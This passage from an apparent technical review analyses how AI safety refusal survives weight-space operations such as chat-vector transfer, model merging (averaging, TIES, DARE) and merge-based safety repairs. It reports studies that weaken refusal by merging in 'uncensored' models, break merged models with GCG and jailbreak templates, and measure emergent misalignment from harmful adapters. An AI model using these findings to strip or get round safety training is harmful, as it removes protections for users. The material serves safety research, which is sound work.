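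The Chinese-LLaMA rows are harder to interpret. Halving the chat vector weakened both instruction following and safety, which looks like partial reversion, but it also changed the language of the answers. At full strength, four fifths of the safety answers were not in Chinese, and many of the model's answers were in English, the main language of Llama 2's own safety training. The low unsafe rate at full strength may therefore be a poor measure of how safe the model would be in Chinese. When the Chinese-LLaMA model had already been fine-tuned on instructions, half the vector kept scores high and unsafe answers at 0.4%, but that model was fairly safe without the vector (1.7%).

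Later studies moved post-training between versions of the same model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, added the Llama 3 difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. At 70 billion parameters, the result averaged about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 Instruct model's performance. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter models give a clearer idea of what moved:

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base plus Llama 3 difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
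|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 32.3 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0 | 81.4 | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 11.3 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| API Bank (tool use) | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 |

The new model scores close to the older official model on MATH and API Bank, where the two official models differ most. It has the abilities that Llama 3's post-training taught, but not the improvements that came with Llama 3.1. If safety behaves the same way, a transferred model would inherit the older model's refusals and the gaps in them.

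This remains a guess, however, because none of the twelve benchmarks tests safety. Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of the added difference between 0.5 and 1.5 and found mostly flat performance curves. Refusal might not be equally stable, given that Chinese-LLaMA's safety fell sharply at half strength, whatever the cause.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, got similar results with Llama and then tested when transfer fails. They fine-tuned successive pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on mathematics and added the updates to the final checkpoint, which scored 65.5% on GSM8K:

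| Source of the update | GSM8K after adding it to the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Early in the main pre-training stage | 19.6% |
| Middle of the main stage | 17.3% |
| End of the main stage | 70.3% |
| Middle of the following mid-training stage | 77.1% |
| Final checkpoint itself (ordinary fine-tuning) | 75.5% |

An update from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as direct fine-tuning, while one from a distant checkpoint destroyed most of the model's existing ability. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two base models are linearly connected. Their main comparisons don't include safety, so a developer who transfers post-training to a new base would have to test refusal separately.

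### Directions and locations

If researchers can add or subtract a behaviour, it has a direction in weight space, but this only weakly localizes the behaviour. The difference between any two checkpoints is by definition a single direction, even if it changes billions of weights in every layer. Steering with w shows that the full set of changes affects the behaviour, but not which changes are necessary.

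Effects can also be additive when they are spread across a network. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) edited layers 11 to 24 of GPT-2 medium to reduce toxicity. The changes in word probabilities from editing each layer separately added up to the change from editing all of them together, and different layers represented toxicity similarly. In that model, subtraction works because many layers each contribute a little.

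A clear direction in the activations need not match the direction of the weight change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an earlier model in which removing one activation direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from the fine-tuning update cut them only to 13%, and the cosine between this direction and the update's output direction was 0.04. Similarly, in the paper's own experiment, removing a subspace from the activations abolished the misalignment, but removing it from the gradient during training did not, so training could produce the behaviour through other weight changes.

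To show that a steering vector w acts through particular layers, researchers would have to add only the part of w in those layers and compare the effect with that of equally large parts from other layers. They would also have to add w without those layers and check whether the behaviour disappears.

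## What happens to safety when models are merged

Merging applies task arithmetic to several experts at once, usually to give one model all their skills. Whether refusal survives depends on which model the experts started from, how much each expert's weights changed, and which rule combines the changes. A developer who merges models for their mathematics or code may assume that refusal survives without checking.

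### Four merging rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one base model into four experts, which change four of its weights as follows:

| Expert | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Code | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Languages | 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Averaging adds up each column and divides by four, which gives (0.2, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25). Task arithmetic multiplies the same sums by a chosen coefficient λ. With λ = 0.4, a common default, the result is (0.32, 0.08, 0.4, 0.4). With λ = 0.25, the result is the same as averaging.

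Under both rules, changes with opposite signs cancel. On weight 2, the safety expert's −0.6 meets 0.4 from mathematics and 0.5 from code, and almost nothing remains. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a rule that limits such interference in three steps:

1. Trim. Keep only each expert's largest changes and set the others to zero. The default is to keep the top 20%. Keeping half in this example leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) for safety, (0, 0.4, 0.5, 0) for mathematics, (0, 0.5, 0, 0.4) for code and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.6) for languages.
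2. Elect a sign. For each weight, compare the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones. On weight 2, the positive side wins by 0.9 to 0.6.
3. Average the winners. For each weight, average only the nonzero changes that have the winning sign. This gives (0.8, 0.45, 0.4, 0.5), which the rule then multiplies by λ, normally 1.

The safety expert's change to weight 1 survives in full, because no other expert changed that weight much. Its change to weight 2 is reversed. TIES can therefore protect a safety update from dilution in some weights and reverse it in others. Song and Zheng consider the rule valuable for merging models aligned to conflicting values, because it preserves the dominant alignment signal in each weight. In a merge with skill experts, however, the dominant change may be unrelated to alignment.

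The fourth rule, DARE (drop and rescale), comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It sets a random share p of each expert's changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the safety expert's changes might become (1.6, 0, 0.2, 0). A change δ keeps its expected value:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ.

Each output of a layer is the sum of many such products, so the random errors partly cancel. Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the weight changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability. This worked for fine-tuned models in which most weights had changed by less than 0.002, but not after continued pre-training, when the changes reached about 0.03. That limit may explain why a model broke when Lan and colleagues dropped half of the difference between its Instruct and Thinking versions, which was unusually large.

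DARE only removes some of the weight changes, and another rule then has to combine those that remain. If that rule is averaging, the expected result is the same as plain averaging without DARE, so DARE alone doesn't prevent dilution. Developers often follow it with the sign election step from TIES, which is called DARE-TIES.

### Dilution and disturbance

Write θ₀ for the raw base model, τ_s for the safety expert's weight difference, and τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ for those of three skill experts with no safety training. Their average is

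θ_merged = ¼[(θ₀ + τ_s) + (θ₀ + τ₁) + (θ₀ + τ₂) + (θ₀ + τ₃)]
= θ₀ + ¼τ_s + ¼(τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃).

Without the last term, this would be the point λ = 0.25 on the line from the base model to the safety expert. Averaging therefore undoes three quarters of the weight change from safety training, as partial reversion would, and adds a quarter of each skill expert's change.

The calculation changes if all four experts descend from one aligned model, θ_A = θ₀ + τ_A. With each expert's difference now measured from θ_A, the average is

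θ_merged = θ_A + ¼(τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + τ₄)
= θ₀ + τ_A + ¼(τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + τ₄).

Every ingredient contains τ_A, so the merge keeps it at full strength. The skill changes can still disturb alignment, as ordinary fine-tuning can. If the four skill changes are equally long and perpendicular to one another, averaging them leaves the merged model half as far from the aligned model as each expert is. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 would leave it twice as far away as each expert.

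When only some of the merged models descend from the aligned model, the alignment vector τ_A has a strength equal to the fraction that do. If two of four do, τ_A is at half strength.

A merged model that keeps a quarter of the alignment weight difference may not keep a quarter of the refusals, because the number that remain depends on the model's refusal margins, as it does in interpolation. The derivation gives only the share of the weight difference that remains, so finding out how often the merged model still refuses requires testing it.

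### The first warnings

The best-known early result comes from *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024). According to Ma and colleagues' summary, merging skill models into an aligned model without precautions made it less safe, judging by Llama-Guard's labels for its responses to fixed prompts. The subtitle suggests that one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe.

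The experts' origins suggest a less dramatic reading, that some of them may not have been aligned before the merge. One was a medical model built on the pre-trained Llama-3-8B, according to its model card, Saama AI Labs' *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*. Another was a reasoning model from a family that started from the original Mistral and Llama-3 models, according to TIGER-Lab's *MAmmoTH2 7B Plus*. Neither card lists an aligned instruct model as the parent.

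Averaging such an expert with the instruct model halves the instruct model's alignment difference, τ_A, even if the expert learned nothing harmful. If the expert's training changed the raw base by τ_B, the expert differs from the instruct model by τ_B − τ_A, so adding any fraction of that difference subtracts the same fraction of τ_A. The medical expert had also had preference training, which may have replaced some of the alignment the merge removed. The early result is good evidence that such merges can be unsafe, but it doesn't separate the effect of a new skill from that of partial reversion.

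### One safety expert among five

Several later studies include a safety-trained model among the models they merge. *MergeBench* (2025) uses experts in mathematics, code, instruction following, languages and safety. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) merges one to five experts of much the same kinds, all trained from a common base. Averaging all five reduces the weight change from safety training to one fifth of its original size.

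Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, used the same five domains to study how long each expert should train before a merge. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each expert they found the number of steps that gave the lowest error on held-out data, then saved versions with between a quarter and five times that number. The merged models had these refusal rates on HarmBench:

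| Merging rule | 0.8B, best length | 2B, best length | 2B, five times as long | 4B, best length | 4B, five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 7.0% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 20.0% | 36.0% | 23.5% | 53.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0% | 37.5% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

At the best training length, the averaged models refused least, as expected if averaging dilutes the safety change. For task arithmetic, Kozodoi and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, so the safety change was at least two and a half times as strong as in the averaged models. TIES can keep a safety change at full strength in weights that the other experts did not change much.

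With longer training, refusal in the averaged 4B model fell from 25.5% to 6.0%. Dilution can't explain this drop. An expert's weights normally keep moving as it trains, so the fifth of the safety expert's change that averaging keeps should also grow, and refusal should rise. Either the other experts' growing changes interfered more, or the safety expert overfitted and got worse on new requests. Testing each safety expert alone at every training length would distinguish these explanations.

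Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training experts past their best length before a TIES or DARE-TIES merge, and report that this strengthens refusal as well as skills. The advice holds for refusal in the 4B model, where the TIES merge's refusal rate rose to 68.5% at three times the best length. But in the 2B model, the rate peaked at the best length and fell to 16.5% at three times that length. The reported rates are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests 200 test requests, so differences of less than about ten points may be chance.

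They also suggest that the safety expert makes a localized change to the weights, which trimming preserves. The refusal rates don't establish this, because TIES keeps large changes wherever they are. A safety update spread over every layer would also survive if its largest entries were large enough.

How much dilution contributed to the low refusal rate also depends on the starting checkpoints. If they had no safety training, nearly all the refusal had to come from the diluted expert. If they could already refuse, merging did not dilute that ability, so the skill experts must have disrupted it badly.

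The study also tested greedy soup, a merging rule that adds experts one at a time and keeps only those that raise the merged model's validation score. Its refusal rates were about as low as those of averaging. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a search guided by accuracy can drop the safety expert.

### Skills merged into an aligned model

Ma and colleagues tested the opposite design, in which the aligned model is the starting point and the merge adds a single skill. They made 120 merged models from three instruct models, two skills, four merging rules and five coefficients between 0.2 and 1. One skill was ordinary mathematics and the other was a public "uncensored" version of the same model, edited to remove refusal. On 400 fixed HarmBench requests, the attack success rates were:

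| Starting model | Before merging | With mathematics | Highest with the uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | down to 9% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | down to 7% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48% | above 48% | 65% |

The mathematics merge seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer at every coefficient, but Ma and colleagues inspected the responses and found that this was largely a scoring error. Most of the difference came from requests for copyrighted text, and these responses passed a stricter check for word-for-word copying. This suggests that the merge left the alignment of these two models roughly intact, as expected if the aligned starting model remains at full strength and the merge adds only a small change.

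Mistral began with much weaker alignment. Merging in either skill raised its attack success rate to between 51% and 65%, with little difference between the harmless skill and the uncensored one. Ma and colleagues infer that any merge breaks weak alignment. Their inference fits the idea that refusal margins are narrow, but it rests on one weakly aligned model.

Merging in a harmless skill can also weaken a well-aligned model. Merging Qwen with a version fine-tuned on Alpaca's harmless instructions raised the attack success rate from 20% to 28%. Merging in a code skill raised it only to 24%, an increase that may be noise.

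The uncensored merges interpolate between the weights of the aligned model (λ = 0) and the uncensored one (λ = 1), which shows how refusal changes between them. In Qwen, attack success rose almost linearly, from 20% to 26% at λ = 0.2, 46% at 0.6 and 61% at the highest point. In Llama, only about two fifths of the increase had appeared by λ = 0.6. Neither curve can be assumed to hold for interpolation towards the raw base model, because removing refusal changes the weights much more narrowly than removing all of post-training.

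Within each combination of model and skill, the choice among the four merging rules changed attack success rates by at most 3.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the large differences between rules that Kozodoi and colleagues found, because with only one skill there are no other experts whose changes could dilute it or have opposite signs. Linear merging and task arithmetic then both calculate θ_A + λτ, while TIES only trims τ and DARE only drops some of its entries at random and rescales the rest.

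### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Ma and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work is that it relied on fixed prompts. They attacked their merged models with GCG, a method that uses gradients to search for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the request. The following attack success rates are for a random 50 of the HarmBench requests, with mathematics merged at λ = 0.6:

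| Model | Fixed prompts | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B with mathematics | 64% | 54% |

The merged Qwen and Llama models look almost equally safe before the attack, but Qwen is more than twice as vulnerable under it. With only 50 requests, the uncertainty is large (17–42% for the merged Qwen), but a longer GCG search widened the gap to 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. A simpler attack tries six public jailbreak templates on each request and counts a success if any of them works. It succeeded on 66–76% of requests to the Qwen mathematics merges and 22–24% of requests to the Llama ones.

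Ma and colleagues then merged weights trained on mathematics into three other aligned models. The merged Gemma-2-9B had an attack success rate of 2% on fixed prompts but 60% with the templates. The rate rose from 14% to 70% for Qwen2.5-14B and stayed at 14% for Phi-4-mini. Which model seems robust also depends on the attack, since GCG hardly succeeded against the merged Gemma but had a 32% success rate on Phi-4-mini.

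These experiments are strong evidence that testing with fixed prompts alone is not enough to approve a merge. They don't show that merging caused the weakness, because the unmerged Gemma was already vulnerable to 64% of the template attacks, and GCG succeeded more often against the unmerged Qwen than against its mathematics merges. Measuring the effect of merging requires running the same attack on the starting model.

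### Experts with unequal weight changes

The strength at which an expert enters the merge is only part of the story, because some experts change their weights far more than others. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of the aligned model Gemma-3-1B-IT on different kinds of safety. One learned to rate how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, from about 9,000 examples. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, from 262,000. They then merged the two with equal weights:

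| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Rating expert | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal expert | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merged models kept refusal but lost harm rating. Spherical interpolation gave almost the same results as averaging, as expected when the weights are so similar.

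Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weight changes. The refusal expert's change was four to five times as large as the rating expert's in every layer. The two changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel. But where their signs conflicted, TIES kept the sign of the larger change 73.5% of the time.

To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal expert on only 9,000 examples, which made its largest weight changes much rarer, and repeated the merges. Under DARE-TIES, correct ratings rose to 20.0% and refusals fell to 29.2%. Correct ratings fell slightly under averaging, to 10.5%, and stayed near zero under TIES. The new refusal expert was also weaker on its own (77.0%), so the run changed two things at once. The results support the size explanation for DARE-TIES but not for averaging.

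Dilution may explain more of the averaging result. Averaging halves the rating expert's change, however large the refusal expert's change is, and half may be too little to teach the task. The researchers could test this by adding half of the rating expert's change to the starting model, without the refusal expert. If ratings collapse there too, the refusal expert didn't overwrite them.

The merged models also may not have lost the ability to recognize harm. The starting model scored 0.3%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four levels of harm, which suggests that it didn't answer in the required form. The merged models may have had the same problem. A linear probe on their activations could test whether they still distinguish levels of harm.

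The same study tried to trace the damage to particular attention heads. For each model, the researchers found a set of heads that was enough to preserve its performance when they fixed the other heads at their average output. Merging by averaging kept 14 of the 17 heads needed only for refusal, but only 13 of the 30 needed only for ratings. The lost heads were scattered across all depths. Under DARE-TIES, only 5 of the 17 refusal heads remained necessary, yet the model refused more than under any other merging rule. So whether particular heads survive is a poor guide to whether a behaviour survives, and there is no sign in these merges of a single region that a developer could protect.

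### Diluted misalignment

Dilution weakens harmful training as well as safety training. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether emergent misalignment passes from a fine-tuned model into a merged one. They used public LoRA adapters that were trained on bad medical or risky financial advice and made Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers on unrelated topics too. Both models started as aligned instruct models, so merging diluted the harmful change but left the original alignment at full strength.

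They mixed the bad-medical adapter either with the financial one, which causes the same broad misalignment, or with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. λ is the partner's share of the mixture, and the table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained:

| λ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
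| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

(For the misaligned partner, 100% would be the weighted average of the two parents' misalignment.)

Halving the harmful weight change removed nearly all the broad misalignment, so behaviour again changed much more than in proportion to the weights. But the misalignment persisted in a merge of two experts trained on different harmful topics. A developer can't rely on merging to dilute misalignment if several of the merged models share it.

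The narrow harm faded more slowly than the broad harm. At λ = 0.4, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four misaligned models and seven values of λ, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Checking a merge only with general questions could therefore miss the harm that the expert learned directly from its training data. The evidence for the financial models is a little weaker, because Zhou and Rodolà had to write their own eight questions for that domain.

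When the partner was not scaled to the same size, a mathematics partner gave the same pattern, but a strongly aligned retrieval adapter removed both kinds of harm when it made up just 10% of the mixture. The size of the partner's weight change seems to have affected the result, as it did for refusal under DARE-TIES.

The merging rules ranked differently here than in the experiments with five experts, so neither TIES nor linear merging is always better at preserving a behaviour. At λ = 0.2 on Qwen, linear merging kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow harm, while TIES kept 26% and 50%. A likely reason is that the misaligned adapter still had 80% of its strength in the linear merge, so TIES had little dilution to prevent, and its trimming and sign election mostly weakened the behaviour.

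Zhou and Rodolà also tested whether the behaviour depends on small weight changes. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the adapter's changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. They conclude that the behaviour comes from the large changes. However, the two versions kept the same number of changes, so the one with the largest changes also had more energy (the sum of the squared changes). If the changes followed a bell curve, the largest quarter would hold about 72% of the energy and a random quarter only 25%. Keeping a random half left 1% of the misalignment, the same as diluting the whole adapter by half.

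Some abilities, including one useful for auditing other models, appear only when a model learns two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A model trained on two tasks uncovered the other model's secret word in 23.7% of cases, compared with at most 9.5% for models trained on either task alone. No merge of the single-task models did better than 12.6%. Most of the weight change from joint training couldn't be expressed as a weighted combination of the two single-task changes, so adjusting the merging coefficients couldn't have reproduced it.

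*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that a merged model can be unsafe even when each of its parents is safe.

### Merging reinforcement-learned models

Most of these experiments merge supervised fine-tunes. Reinforcement learning visibly changes far fewer weights, so its updates might seem less likely to collide. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that they merged worse. These are the accuracies for two pairs of mathematics models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

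| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| First reinforcement-learned model | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| Second reinforcement-learned model | 90.8% | 80.1% |
| Their average | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Their TIES merge | 74.9% | 55.0% |
| First supervised model | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| Second supervised model | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| Their average | 94.2% | 71.9% |

The average of the two reinforcement-learned models scored below the starting model on both tests. Dilution would only pull the merged model back towards the starting model, so if the scores are accurate, the two updates must have interfered with each other.

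Wu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates. They found that the updates of two reinforcement-learned models were nearly perpendicular in each layer, and they interpret these as two different shortcuts to the same skill. Averaging would then weaken both shortcuts without completing either. When they projected the models' activations onto two dimensions, those of the merged supervised model lay in a region that its parents' activations often occupied, while those of the merged reinforcement-learned model fell in a less stable region between its parents' activations.

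Perpendicular updates can't be the whole explanation, because many supervised updates are nearly perpendicular too, including the refusal and rating updates in the Gemma merges. The sparsity also comes partly from rounding, as the 32-bit copies of reinforcement-learned weights show.

Some of the accuracies may also depend on how the models format their answers. A coding model in the same study scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but 57.3% on the much harder MATH. It probably could solve the GSM8K problems, but the scorer failed to find its answers. If merging changes how a model presents its answers, the same scoring error could make a merged model look better or worse than it is. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would help check this.

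When two models' updates to a weight have opposite signs, a rule proposed by Wu and colleagues keeps the update from the model whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight. This raised the merged model's scores to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, much better than averaging but only about the level of the shared starting model.

They tested mathematics and code, not refusal, so it is unknown whether safety training done separately with reinforcement learning merges as badly. Preference training has a more predictable problem because its updates can be very small, as in OLMo 2 1B. If a developer teaches refusal with DPO and merges the result with a supervised skill expert from the same aligned model, TIES would resolve most sign conflicts in favor of the skill expert, as it did for the refusal expert in Gemma.

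## Merging used to keep or restore safety

Fine-tuning an aligned model on a harmless task can weaken its refusals, as it did in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. The developer still has the aligned weights and may be able to restore the refusals by mixing those weights back in. In the sweeps from Llama 2 to its chat version, partial reversion moved the model towards the base weights and risked weakening refusal. Here it moves the fine-tuned model towards the aligned weights, so it should strengthen refusal but risk weakening the new skill.

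The damage may be shallow enough for a small correction to work. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples weakened the safety of models from two families, and that training on ten safety examples then brought attack success down to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Adding a fixed prefix, with no change to the weights, cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. A small amount of extra safety training is therefore an alternative to merging that takes little data or compute. The main advantage of merging is that some merges need no safety data.

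### Mixing the aligned weights back in

The simplest repair interpolates between the two models:

θ(λ) = θ_aligned + λ(θ_fine-tuned − θ_aligned),

where λ is 0 at the aligned model and 1 at the fine-tuned one. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on several models and tasks. They report that merging reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task, without any additional safety data.

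Such a merge is unlikely to break the model, because a fine-tune usually stays close to its parent. Song and Zheng show that averaging two trained models gives a model whose loss exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss curves.

Thresholds can explain why a short step back might restore refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin in favour of refusing a harmful request is +4 in the aligned model and −1 in the fine-tuned one. If it changes evenly, then

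margin(λ) = 4 − 5λ,

which reaches zero at λ = 0.8. Undoing slightly more than a fifth of the fine-tuning would bring the refusal back, and the model would keep almost four fifths of the weight change that taught it the task.

*SafeMERGE* gives a rough idea of the real trade-off. It describes LoRA fine-tuning of four aligned models on GSM8K, followed by several repairs, one of them a half-strength merge with the aligned model. "Harmful" is the share of responses to DirectHarm, a list of harmful requests, that Llama-Guard rated unsafe:

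| Model | Measure | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Half-strength merge | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Maths | 22.7% | 27.4% | 25.9% | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| | Harmful | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| | Harmful | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Maths | 58.4% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 60.7% | 72.9% |
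| | Harmful | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 18.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths | 54.6% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 56.3% | 78.4% |
| | Harmful | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 10.1% |

The half-strength merge kept between 50% and 93% of the gain in maths and removed at least 56% of the rise in harmful answers. The exact mixture is uncertain because the printed formula adds half of the aligned model's weights to all of the fine-tuned model's, which would make most weights about one and a half times as large as they should be. The merged models' maths scores all lie between those of the two models that were combined, so the code probably averaged the models in some form.

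### Adding a safety vector

Interpolation shrinks everything that fine-tuning taught, including the useful part. An earlier method, RESTA, leaves the fine-tuning in place and adds something to it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, trained a copy of the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The aligned weights minus the weights of this harmful copy give a safety vector, and the repaired model is

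θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γ(θ_aligned − θ_harmful),

with γ = 0.5. In the terms of task arithmetic, this subtracts half of a harmful task vector. They could have used the difference between the chat model and its base, but that difference also contains training in helpfulness.

They applied the vector to Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on mathematics. GPT-4 judged the responses. Averaged over the five tasks, the shares rated unsafe were:

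| Questions and type of fine-tuning | Aligned model | Fine-tuned | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, LoRA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% |
| CatQA, all weights | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA, LoRA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| HarmfulQA, all weights | 1.5% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

HarmfulQA is a better test than CatQA because the safety vector was derived from 100 CatQA questions. Adding the vector lowered task scores by about 2.4% on average after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. The vector helped less on a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, where it lowered the fully fine-tuned model's rate of unsafe answers from 45.5% to 24.1%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

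Researchers with competing methods got weaker results from RESTA. In the GSM8K comparison above, which used different harmful examples to build the vector, RESTA kept about half of the maths gain in Llama-2 and less than a tenth in Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found no loss in GSM8K score on Llama-2. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that RESTA raised the average safety score of eight public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing method carefully, but public fine-tunes are closer to what a developer has to repair than checkpoints trained by a method's inventors.

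Some newer methods add less to the weights. *LSSF* (2026) keeps only low-rank components of the safety vector. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights, the opposite of the edit by Arditi and colleagues.

MergeAlign goes the other way and uses all of post-training as its safety vector. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, calculate

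θ_merged = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_aligned,

with both differences at full strength. Since θ_base + τ_domain is simply the domain expert, this is the same sum as adding a chat vector. Their experts in medicine and finance were built on the raw Llama-3-8B, so the merge supplied alignment instead of restoring it. The safety columns give the share of answers to 659 red-team prompts that a classifier rated safe:

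| Model | Medical tests | Safe | Financial tests | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 51.6 | 22.6% | 68.9 | 22.6% |
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Expert after preference training with LoRA | 59.8 | 45.8% | 74.1 | 49.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

The merged models were about as safe as the instruct model and, on average, scored almost as well as the experts, though they lost some expertise. On one set of questions about financial reports, accuracy fell from the expert's 74.4 to 67.6. On a sentiment test it rose from 65.6 to 74.3, probably because the instruct model was already better than the expert at that test.

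Thakkar and colleagues also tried the recipe on Qwen2.5. It made a coding model safer with little loss of performance, but it made Qwen2.5-Math-7B both less safe and worse at mathematics. They suspect that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The distance between the models' weights may be enough to explain the harm, since the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model that Altaf measured was very far from its general-purpose counterpart, and updates transferred poorly between distant OLMo 2 checkpoints.

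### Choosing which matrices to merge

SafeMERGE tries to spare the new skill by merging only where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It starts by training a second LoRA update, ΔW_s, on up to 2,500 safety examples. For each matrix that the task's own update ΔW_f changed, it then calculates

ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f),

where C is the faster of Safe LoRA's two formulas, built from the difference between the aligned and base models. If ρ is below a threshold of about 0.7, SafeMERGE replaces the update with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s, where α is typically 0.7 or 0.8. Other matrices keep the task update unchanged.

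SafeMERGE gave the best results of any repair in the GSM8K table. In Llama-3.1-8B, merging 29 of the 64 adapted matrices reduced harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8% with no loss in maths accuracy. That is lower than the aligned model's 11.3%, so the method did more than restore the safety lost in fine-tuning. The extra safety presumably came from the new safety examples, since the safety-trained model on its own gave 6.3% harmful answers. Plain interpolation uses no such examples, so a fairer comparison is with mixing 2,500 safety examples into the maths training data, which gave 12.5% harmful answers and 77.4% accuracy. SafeMERGE still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

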